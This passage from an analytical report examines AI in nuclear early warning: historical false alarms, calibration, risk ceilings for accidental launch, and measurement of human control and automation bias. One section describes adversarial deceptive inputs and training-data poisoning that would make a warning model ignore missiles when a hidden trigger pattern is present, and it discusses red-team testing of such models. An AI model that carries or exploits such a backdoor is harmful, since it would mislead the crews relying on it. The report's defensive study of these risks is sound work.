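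A tool can be less dangerous in such cases if it flags inputs unlike anything in its training data. Testers can measure how many unfamiliar inputs it flags and how many ordinary ones it flags by mistake. Mistaken flags matter because a crew that sees the flag every day will soon ignore it.

Many models also attach a confidence to each result. These confidences are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, about 90% of the objects that a calibrated model labels as missiles with 90% confidence should turn out to be missiles. Testers can check calibration for ordinary launches by comparing the model's confidence with the outcomes.

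They can't check it in the same way for attacks, and the training data can make the number seriously misleading. Developers often include roughly equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, so that the model has enough examples of each. If such a model displays a 99.9% chance of attack, that figure is right only if half of all periods contain an attack. If the real chance of an attack in a given period, before considering the evidence, is 1 in 10 million, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.01%. A tool that displayed 99.9% to a warning crew would overstate the chance by a factor of about 10,000, even if it were perfectly calibrated on its test set.

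A warning tool would be safer if it displayed how strongly the evidence favours a launch and left people to estimate the chance of an attack. The wording also matters. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that recognises a missile being fuelled. Labelling this "preparing to launch" instead of "fueling" would add a conclusion that may be wrong. A warning tool could similarly report "infrared source consistent with a missile" rather than "attack".

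### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

How much a better detector would have helped depends on where each fault occurred. The best records are the two senators' account and *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (Government Accountability Office, 1981), which covers the same events.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing new software at its headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The U.S. Space Force says the test simulated a third world war and was meant to use an off-line backup system. Instead, the simulated attack entered the live warning system. The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data flowed for three minutes, and that NORAD took eight minutes from when the data appeared to assess that no attack was under way. By then the military had launched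 ten fighters. The President's airborne command post also took off, without the President.

A learned classifier would probably not have helped, and it might have made things worse. The false data came from a simulation designed to look like a Soviet attack. Developers of a warning model would have to train it on similar simulations, so it could have classified the test as an almost perfect example of an attack. Checking the raw sensor data, which contained no launches, could expose the error. An AI tool might have made that check a little faster, but ordinary software could also have done it, or could have labelled the test data as a test.

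NORAD responded by moving software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. Its commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure, according to the National Security Archive. Testing can therefore fail to reveal a fault even when investigators already know it exists.

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and ICBMs, falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, while NORAD said it had no indication of any launch. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs. The Pentagon's command centre received different false indications.

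The fault was in equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The error recurred on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. Even so, Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

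Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different information. They could check the sensor data themselves because the warning satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. The radars that watched for ICBMs sent data only to NORAD. If the false reports had involved only those radars, the other command posts would have had to rely on NORAD to check them.

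An AI tool that analysed satellite or radar data would have made no difference in June 1980, because the fault came after the analysis. A tool that compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data could have caught it. But NORAD dealt with the problem using error-detecting codes, conventional software that traced each message through its preparation, and a screen that showed its staff what they were sending. It also stopped using attack-warning messages to test the lines. The chip cost 46 cents. GAO (1985) told Congress that the fixes to the chip, the test procedures and the test site eventually cost over $16 million.

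A modern language model could have hidden one of the clues by turning the random numbers into a fluent summary for the Strategic Air Command, such as "multiple submarine launches, followed by ICBMs". The officers might then not have noticed that the numbers made no sense.

The case for AI is stronger in two less famous incidents. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo detected a rocket body close to falling out of orbit and generated a false launch report. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes the same false alarm, in which radar data seemed to show a submarine launch off Oregon. Odom, a White House military aide, said he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". Software that weighed the object's speed, shape and altitude, as Northrop's is meant to do, might have ruled out a missile. A quick check against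 a good catalogue of orbiting objects might have done so too.

On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands for troop training. They were real missiles, and the early track of one was consistent with an impact in the United States. A better model of the flight path might have ruled that out sooner, but the crew couldn't have used it to determine whether the Soviet Union intended an attack. GAO accepted that sensors could produce such errors again "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

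The public record of the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is thinner and rests largely on the account of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer. Satellite data indicated that the United States had launched several ICBMs. According to Depp and Scharre, Petrov judged the alarm a malfunction because it showed suspiciously few missiles and the ground radars had not detected any. Investigators later traced the alarm to a computer that had classified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

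This is the strongest case for a better classifier, because the original mistake was a misclassification. A model trained on many recordings of sunlit cloud might have rejected the signal. But the error required the satellites to be in an unusual position relative to the sun and the clouds, and the model might have failed as well if the developers had no recordings of that alignment. If they had some, they could probably have written an ordinary rule to exclude it.

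Petrov's reasons were good but wouldn't be reliable in every case. Ground radars can't see a distant missile until it rises above their horizon, so the lack of a radar detection means little in the first minutes. Dismissing an attack because it is small would also be a mistake if an enemy launched only a few missiles. A model trained mostly on simulated mass attacks might have correctly rejected the 1983 alarm because it showed so few missiles, and its developers would have had to test it against small attacks to discover the weakness. The false alarm counts as a detector error whether or not Soviet leaders would have acted on it.

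### Errors that an adversary causes

The errors discussed so far are accidents, but an adversary can also cause errors deliberately, either by feeding deceptive inputs to a working model or by corrupting its training data. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment lists both among the dangers of AI in early warning, and adds that the opacity of large models could allow such attacks to spread unnoticed.

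A deceptive input is a signal that someone has designed to make a model misclassify it. It might make a harmless object look like a missile or a missile look harmless. The usual error rates are a poor measure of this danger because they show how often a model errs under ordinary conditions, and an adversary doesn't choose conditions at random. A model with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 could still misclassify one type of signal every time, and an adversary would need to find only that type.

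Corrupted training data can be harder to detect. An attacker might insert examples that teach a model to ignore missiles whenever a rare pattern is present. The model would work normally in every other case, so it could pass 300,000 trials without an error if none of them contained the pattern. The 3/*n* rule would not bound the model's error rate when the pattern is present.

Missile warning has an unusual weakness because much of the real data on an adversary's missiles comes from that adversary's own test launches. A government that knew the United States was training a model on those launches could vary them to mislead the model. This may be expensive, and there is no public evidence that anyone has tried it. Still, a reviewer should ask how much of the training data an adversary could influence, and whether the model still works when trained without that data.

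Even an unconvincing false alarm can help an attacker. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers realised that the data of June 1980 were wrong. They asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. An adversary might create that situation on purpose so that the crew distrusts the genuine warning.

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department, provides some support for this concern. In its tabletop exercise, participants had more confidence in human advice than in AI decision-support tools. They also discussed how corrupted data could lead to paralysis as well as escalation. One exercise can't show how trained warning crews would behave, and crews may also trust a tool too much. But the exercise suggests that testers should count a correct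 warning that nobody believes as a missed attack.

Red-team tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, are the main way to study errors that someone causes deliberately. Any results for real warning software would probably be secret.

Such a test can prove that a weakness exists and show how much effort an attack takes. For example, ten specialists who know how the model works might need four weeks to find an input that reliably hides a missile, while a team without that knowledge might find nothing. A reviewer can use these results to compare two tools if the teams that tested each one had similar skills, time and access. If no team finds a weakness, the result shows only that the tool resisted those people for that long, and a reviewer can't convert it into a probability that an adversary would fail.

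The test should also cover the systems connected to the model. Shanahan warns that errors from adversarial manipulation could spread through them. When a deception succeeds, the red team should follow it to the next step and check whether the separate radar evidence exposes it or the same trick corrupts both channels. If the model merges the two channels before people see them, a single deception may be enough to mislead them.

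## Setting a limit on the probability of accidental launch

The danger of a warning tool depends on what people do after an alarm, so its false-alarm rate alone doesn't show how dangerous it is. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch and judge each combination of AI and other systems against it. Their example of a limit is 1 in 10 million per year.

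### The argument for a ceiling

Saltini and Pan argue that a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a low risk of accidental launch. Operators may trust an AI tool too much or too little, and an error can pass through several systems before anyone notices it. A state could therefore keep its promise of human control and still become more likely to launch by mistake.

They also argue that rules about particular technologies become outdated, because states will use AI in different ways and new models will fail in ways that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. The outcome that matters is an accidental launch, and a limit on its probability would apply whether the command system runs on floppy disks or the latest AI.

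The precedent cited for such a limit is civil nuclear power. US regulators at first prescribed safety features, such as backup systems, without estimating how likely each accident was. They began to estimate those probabilities with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and did so more widely after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They also began to require results instead of particular equipment. The regulator illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which lets the skydiver choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

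Saltini and Pan conclude that the United States and China should adopt the goal that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then agree on numerical limits that express that goal.

The point about human control is sound, but the argument about verification is weaker. Saltini and Pan object that rules about AI would be very hard to verify. A probability that a government calculated from secret data about its own sensors and crews would also be very hard to verify.

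### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Saltini and Pan would use probabilistic risk assessment to check a system against the limit. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and map what could follow from each. An event tree works forwards from the starting event, branching on whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

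In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system reports a threat that doesn't exist. Other systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, operators may check the original sensor readings. If the operators don't either, the false data move on and officers prepare strike recommendations from them. For each starting event, the analysts calculate:

accidental launches per year = (starting events per year) × P(first safeguard fails) × P(second safeguard fails, given that the first has failed) × …

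They add up the results for all the starting events and compare the total with the limit. If the total is above the limit, the state must remove a risky use of AI or strengthen a safeguard.

The Department of Defense already uses this method for weapons. Its *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of a manual since replaced, included the method among three ways of assessing a weapon system. The replacement, the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), makes the Defense Threat Reduction Agency responsible for estimating the probabilities of credible weapon accidents. The government therefore has some of the expertise it would need, though that expertise is in weapon accidents rather than errors in warning.

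### The warhead limits of 1968

A typical US requirement in the 1960s limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from a component failure to 1 in a million. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official in charge of atomic energy matters, worried that this limit had no unit. If it meant 1 in a million per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would have a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Stevens (2001), a former Sandia safety manager, writes in his history *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that such a risk was clearly unacceptable politically.

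Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set two limits for a warhead before launch:

- 1 in a billion over the warhead's lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- 1 in a million per accident, such as a fire or an aircraft crash.

For 10,000 warheads, the lifetime limit implied a total risk of 1 in 100,000, which Stevens calls probably acceptable.

The wording made these limits much easier to check. Each has a unit, and both cover only malfunctions of the warhead's own parts, so nobody had to estimate what a president or a launch crew might do. The accident limit also assumes that the accident has already happened, so engineers could study whether a bomb would survive a crash without predicting how often bombers crash.

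Even so, they couldn't confirm the numbers for the weapons they had. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics. Some contractors produced fault trees with probabilities of 1 in 10 billion or less, but Stevens recalls that no data could have existed to support those numbers.

Sandia's engineers responded by changing the weapons. They put the parts that cause a detonation behind barriers, with switches that open only for a complex coded signal and lock if they receive a wrong one. They also made some vital parts from materials that melt early in a fire, so that the weapon stops working before the barriers fail. If two such safeguards each fail in 1 accident in 1,000, and fail independently, both will fail in 1 accident in a million. Engineers can support a figure of 1 in 1,000 with tests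 and models much more easily than they can support 1 in a million directly. But the change was slow, and only half the stockpile had the new design in 1990.

The Department of the Air Force also sets a numerical limit on accidental launch. Its *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023), the general companion to its software manual, requires the probability of an inadvertent programmed launch to be below 1 in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime. Across 400 missiles, the limit is 1 in 2.5 billion. The same per-missile limit was already in its *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994).

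This limit covers only faults and failures in the weapon system. The manual describes the failure to prevent for the other functions, but has "Not applicable" for authorisation. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning and every missile worked as designed, the launch wouldn't count against the limit. Saltini and Pan's ceiling would cover that case, the one that AI in warning and decision support is most likely to affect.

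### The reactor safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US civil reactors, issued its safety goals in 1986. Their general aim was for nuclear power to add no significant risk to people's lives and health. According to an NRC staff paper, one of the numerical objectives is that an average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported a similar objective of 0.1% for cancer deaths.

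Deaths from rare accidents are hard to measure, so the NRC also used events that occur earlier in an accident. Saltini and Pan cite its 1986 benchmark for a large release of radioactive material, less than 1 in a million per year of reactor operation. Damage to the reactor core normally comes before such a release. According to the NRC (2000), its safety advisers had recommended making a limit on core damage a fundamental goal, set at 1 in 10,000 a year.

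At that rate, 100 reactors would have about one damaged core per century, so a few decades of operation could show that an estimate was far too low. Pumps, valves and emergency generators also fail often enough in normal service for engineers to count the failures, and the NRC can inspect a plant's records. There is no comparable record of presidents responding to convincing false alarms.

Even with this evidence, the NRC didn't turn its goals into a pass-or-fail test. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) told the commissioners that the 1986 statement "was not a regulation", though it had influenced the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants needed changes.

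Saltini and Pan's figure needs more work before anyone could use it in the same way. They seem to mean 1 in 10 million a year for each state, but they don't say so, which leaves some of the ambiguity that Walske removed. If nine nuclear-armed states each just met the limit, the total risk would be nearly 1 in a million a year. If the limit applied to each weapon instead, a state with 1,000 weapons could have a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

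They also don't explain why 1 in 10 million is the right number. The NRC tied its objectives to risks that people already live with. According to Weaver, an early Pentagon study similarly assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs, though few people would accept the second figure today.

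### A chain with an AI tool in it

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a warning system produces a serious false alarm once every ten years, or 0.1 a year. The warning staff fail to reject 1% of these alarms, and 1% of the alarms they fail to reject lead to a launch. The probability of an accidental launch from this cause is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

A contractor then offers an AI tool that halves the number of serious false alarms. The staff come to rely on it, and their failure rate rises to 3%.

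| | Present system | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms per year | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Share that the staff fail to reject | 1% | 3% |
| Share of those that lead to a launch | 1% | 1% |
| Accidental launches per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 |

The tool works as the contractor promised, so a reviewer who tested only the software would have approved it, even though the risk of an accidental launch rises by 50 percent.

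The tool reduces the risk if the staff's failure rate is below 2% and increases it if the rate is above 2%. At 2%, the benefit of fewer alarms equals the harm from worse checking.

The share of false alarms that the staff mistake for real attacks could rise from 1% to 2% even if they checked as carefully as before. Suppose the old system produced 100 false alarms and the staff mistook one for a real attack. If the tool removes 50 that they would have rejected anyway, they still make one mistake, but in 50 false alarms instead of 100. The tool has saved them work without reducing the risk of accidental launch. Any rise above 2% would have to come from something else, such as over-reliance on the tool or lack of practice.

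Exercises with simulated false alarms could be used to estimate how often staff would fail to reject one, although over-reliance is hard to measure. If staff rejected 150 false alarms in a row, their failure rate would probably be below 2%, by the 3/*n* rule. But staff with a true failure rate of 1% would reject all 150 only about one time in five, so a fair test would need several hundred alarms.

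### No data on leaders

The 1% for leaders is the least reliable number in the chain, because no US president is known to have faced a false alarm that the warning staff had accepted as real. The historical record is also too short to check the total. The United States has had missile-warning radars since 1960, and 66 years without an accidental launch shows only that the annual probability is probably below about 1 in 22. Showing in the same way that it is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million years without an accidental launch.

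Comparing the two systems avoids much of this problem, because the leaders' 1% is the same in both columns and cancels out. If the true figure were 10%, both totals would be ten times higher and the tool would still increase the risk by half. Saltini and Pan's broad goal is that AI should not add to the risk, and a relative limit also fits that goal better than their absolute number does.

The share of false alarms that lead to a launch cancels out only if the tool doesn't change how leaders behave. It might, because a president who knows that false alarms have become rarer may take the next one more seriously. If that share doubled, halving the number of false alarms would not reduce the risk of accidental launch, even if staff checked alarms just as well as before. For a language model that writes the president's briefing, it would be a poor assumption from the start that the share cancels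 out.

A relative limit also leaves in place the present risk, which may already be too high. And if reviewers allowed each new tool to raise the risk by 5%, fifteen tools would roughly double it. They could prevent this by comparing every proposal with the system as it stood on a fixed date.

An absolute limit can be informative even without a precise estimate of how often leaders would launch in response to an alarm that the staff accepted. In the example, the present system would meet the limit of 1 in 10 million only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those alarms led to a launch. Nobody could show that, so a reviewer would have to report that the system can't be shown to meet the limit. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They argue that the effort would still be worthwhile because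 it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees.

### Links that fail together

Multiplying average failure rates can give an estimate that is far too low if the same conditions weaken several safeguards. Suppose that 1 false alarm in 100 comes during a severe crisis, when the staff would mistake half of all false alarms for real attacks and leaders would launch after half of those. At other times, each rate is about 0.5%. Each rate averages about 1% over all false alarms, but the probability of an accidental launch is about 1 in 4,000 a year, 25 times the original estimate.

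The method can account for this if analysts use the probability that leaders launch given that the staff have already accepted the alarm. In this example it is 25%, whereas an estimate based on exercises in calm conditions would be 0.5%.

AI can create the same problem if one model supplies both the warning display and the summary that leaders read. An error that convinced the staff would probably convince the leaders too. Weaver notes that warhead safeguards are harder to keep independent of each other as a design grows more complex.

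He also suggests redesigning parts of command and control so that they fail safe, as modern warheads do, without blocking genuine messages. For example, an AI display could switch back to the separate infrared and radar readings when it receives unfamiliar data. This would make the safeguards more independent, which may help more than estimating their dependence more accurately.

### Adversaries and causes nobody listed

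A failure rate per year suits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker chooses the moment. Stevens met a similar problem around 1970, when he asked a small group to work out what level of risk from plutonium contamination the public might accept. The work stopped because deliberate unauthorised acts were so difficult to deal with. The 1996 manual dealt with deliberate launches in a separate analysis, which the Department of Defense allowed to be qualitative.

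Walske's accident limit suggests a partial solution. A reviewer could assume that an adversary has already fooled one sensor, and set a limit on the probability that the remaining safeguards also fail. Red teams could then test those safeguards without anyone having to predict how often attacks will happen, though the tests would still have their usual limitations.

Accidental causes can be missing from the list as well. Sandia's engineers used the wiring of an imaginary electric stove as an unclassified stand-in for a weapon's circuits, and tried to calculate every way it could malfunction. The number of possible failure paths made the task impractical, even on the laboratory's fastest scientific computer. A warning network is far larger, and Saltini points out that advances in AI may bring new risks that nobody can predict yet. A risk assessment's total therefore leaves out any cause that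 the assessors failed to imagine. In 1979, for example, a test simulation entered the live warning system, which an analyst working a year earlier could easily have omitted from the list.

### False precision

The example's answer of 1 in 100,000 is less exact than it looks. If each of the three estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, the probability could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. The extremes are unlikely, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the range includes the proposed limit. An official who wanted to approve the system could choose optimistic estimates that put it under the limit.

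Stevens distrusted such numbers so much that he and a colleague agreed not to put probabilities in nuclear safety analyses. He still encouraged using fault trees to show how a system could fail. The same approach would suit NC3. Reviewers could publish a range instead of a single number and report which estimate would have to change to reverse the verdict. In the example, they would tell the contractor to measure the staff's failure rate before spending more on the detector.

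Saltini and Pan accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that risk assessment deals poorly with human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, and would keep several layers of safeguards whatever the calculation showed. The National Institute for Deterrence Studies, a US research group, discussed their proposal in the podcast episode *AI in NC3*. The hosts considered whether the reactor model can apply to NC3, focusing on human factors and on the benefits and risks for deterrence. The concern about human factors is serious because two of the three numbers in the example describe people. Deterrence raises a different problem that better estimates wouldn't solve.

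### The missing limit on failing to respond

A limit on the probability of accidental launch covers only the "never" half of the always/never requirement, so a state could meet any limit by switching off its warning system. Warhead designers faced the same conflict between safety and reliability. Weaver recounts that when Sandia's engineers wanted to add a safety switch to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the weapons less reliable.

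A complete standard would need a second limit, on the probability that the United States fails to respond to a real attack when the President has decided to. Regular trials of the launch system provide some of the evidence. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of STRATCOM's instruction on testing, describes these trials, which include simulated Minuteman launches twice a year. The results are classified, and the institute argues that STRATCOM's methods may overstate how well the system would work in a war. It also finds that AI would need measures that the instruction doesn't contain, such as the reliability of algorithms.

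With both limits, a reviewer could approve a tool that reduced one risk without increasing the other. Many tools will reduce one and increase the other, and then someone has to decide how much of the increase to accept, including any harm to deterrence. The NRC's goals are little help with that decision, because reactor operators who are in doubt can shut the reactor down, and a mistaken shutdown usually loses little more than some electricity. A warning and command system has no equivalent safe state during a possible attack.

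## Measuring human control

The estimated risk of an accidental launch depends heavily on how often warning staff reject false alarms, and a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't guarantee any particular rate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreement on what such statements mean in practice.

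### Approval, veto and effective control

"Human control" can refer to at least three arrangements:

- formal approval, the narrow sense of "human in the loop": the system can't act until a person agrees;
- supervision with a veto: the system acts by itself unless a person stops it;
- effective control: the person understands the output, has the time and independent information to challenge it, and does challenge it when it is wrong.

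A person can formally approve everything a program does without effectively controlling it. Suppose a warning program shows an operator 500 alerts during an exercise, and the trainers know that ten of them are false. The operator spends about four seconds on each alert and approves all 500, including the ten false ones.

A veto can also fail to give an operator real control. Suppose an AI agent that defends a network will cut off a suspect relay after 60 seconds unless an operator objects, but checking the relay takes three minutes. The operator must decide whether to block the agent before knowing whether it is right.

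The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) explains that having a human "in the loop" has historically meant having a person "verify and analyze the information" from the command system, deal with technical problems and make the launch decision. An operator who sees only a model's conclusion can't verify the information because they have nothing to check it against.

The President may be in the weakest position to question AI's influence. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events, particularly if it was used in an intelligence system outside nuclear command and control. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Disclosure wouldn't give the President more time, but without it the President and advisers wouldn't know to ask for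 a second source.

A single approval can also cover many machine decisions. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi imagined a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region would strike their targets without separate approval. He was speculating about the next 30 years and said no US nuclear delivery system works this way now. In his scenario, the president would have formally approved the whole operation while knowing very little about most of what the machines then did.

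The Arms Control Association proposes separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, and requiring a person to translate the output of the first into input for the second. This "firebreak" would stop a software error from passing directly between them, but the error would still get through if the person simply retyped the warning system's output. The firebreak's value therefore depends on how well that person catches errors, which an exercise can measure.

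### What to measure

Testers can turn effective control into five measurements.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct advice | Among cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the tool is right, the share in which the person changes the answer | Staff keep their own mistakes |
| Rejection of wrong advice | Among cases where the tool is wrong, the share in which the person's final answer is right | Staff do worse than they would without the tool |
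| Time to challenge | Time from a wrong output to an objection backed by evidence | Staff need longer than an attack would allow |
| Performance when the tool is withdrawn | Accuracy and speed just after testers switch off the tool during an exercise | Staff do worse than crews that never had it |
| Skill after long use | Unaided tests before the tool arrives and at regular intervals afterwards | Skill falls faster than in crews without the tool |

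Assessors have to measure both how often a crew accepts the tool's correct advice and how often it rejects the wrong advice. Either rate alone can mislead, because a crew that ignores the tool will reject all its wrong advice and one that always obeys it will accept all its correct advice.

Testers should report the share of crews that object before the deadline, as well as the average time to challenge. If half the crews find an error in one minute and the other half need six, no crew took close to the average of three and a half minutes. Testers should also record how soon crews decide, because workshop participants worried that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster. If a tool delivers its assessment two minutes earlier but the crew decides three minutes earlier, the crew has one minute less to think.

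Understanding is harder to measure than speed. Testers could ask staff to explain which sensor readings support the tool's conclusion and what evidence would change it. They could then alter one of those readings and see whether the staff notice that the conclusion no longer follows.

### A drill in which the average misleads

In a hypothetical example, a warning centre tests a tool on 200 recorded and simulated cases. The tool is right in 180 and wrong in 20. One group of staff judges all 200 cases without the tool's advice, and a similar group judges them with it.

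| | Staff without the tool | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in the 180 cases where the tool is right | 155 (86%) | 171 (95%) |
| Right, in the 20 cases where the tool is wrong | 15 (75%) | 8 (40%) |
| Right, in all 200 cases | 170 (85%) | 179 (89.5%) |

A contractor could truthfully report that the tool raised accuracy from 85% to 89.5%. But the human is in the loop for the cases where the tool is wrong, and in those cases the staff's accuracy fell from 75% without the tool to 40% with it.

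The improvement in the average also depends on how often the tool is wrong. At these rates, aided and unaided staff would do equally well overall if the tool were wrong in about 20% of cases, and aided staff would do worse if it were wrong more often. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time in tests could easily be wrong more than 20% of the time in a war, when the data are unlike its training data.

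A reviewer could therefore require that aided staff do no worse than unaided staff when the tool is wrong, a standard the tool in this drill would fail. The centre might then change the display so that staff record their own judgement before they see the tool's advice, and repeat the drill. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research which found that the best designs for limiting over-reliance encourage people to think critically and check the output independently. This supports trying the new display, but the centre would still need to repeat the drill to find out whether it works for this crew.

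Twenty cases of wrong advice are too few for a firm result. If aided staff get 8 of 20 right, their true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. If they got 80 of 200 right, the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

The testers have to plant these errors, because a good tool makes too few on its own. But staff who see an error in every tenth case will become suspicious, whereas they may stop checking a tool that errs once in a thousand cases. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A drill with many planted errors will therefore tend to make human control look better than it is in daily service. Testers can reduce this problem by hiding a few errors among months of routine work, though collecting 200 will then take much longer.

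### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

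After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their mind. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

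Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, made some difference. After Horowitz and Kahn allowed for other factors, the predicted chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about their knowledge of it.

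This could mean that a short introductory course makes warning staff more reliant on AI than no course at all. But the experiment compared different people at one point in time and didn't train anyone, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of a course.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who does little better than chance can quite reasonably follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The experiment is better evidence of what makes people follow advice than of how often trained staff would follow it wrongly.

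Competence seemed to make people less likely to change their answers on AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. A well-tested human analyst's advice was at least as persuasive as a well-tested AI's. A test of an AI tool should therefore include a group with a human adviser, or the reviewer may attribute errors to the AI that any adviser would cause.

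Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the comparison group switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

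These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers considered only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The second pair is more useful for a warning centre because it describes what people do when the tool makes a mistake.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer, and the number of trials used for the figure is about the same as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch. A warning centre should measure acceptance of correct advice only when the person's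 first answer was wrong.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but their training may not be the reason. They got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, although the adjusted comparison took this into account. They also knew more about AI, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly. Cadets are not experienced warning crews, and a mistake in an online survey has no real consequences for them.

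Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Relying more on the tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. But a missile-warning tool can be "extensively tested" on peacetime data and simulations without anyone knowing how it would perform in an attack. Nuclear command staff who respond to that label as the cadets did could trust the tool too much.

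Neither experiment could test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the tool raised no alert. In early warning, such an error could mean missing a real attack. A drill should therefore include cases in which the raw sensor data show a launch but the tool raises no alert.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In 2003, during the Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friend from foe. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the problem worse.

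In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own wrong judgement.

A rule that made operators more sceptical might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would not have helped aboard the *Vincennes*. The Patriot case also suggests that testing individual operators isn't enough. If a crew has standing orders to trust the automatic setting, an alert operator may follow them and still fire at the wrong aircraft. A realistic drill has to use the centre's actual procedures, including any penalty for delaying or overruling the system.

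### Loss of skill

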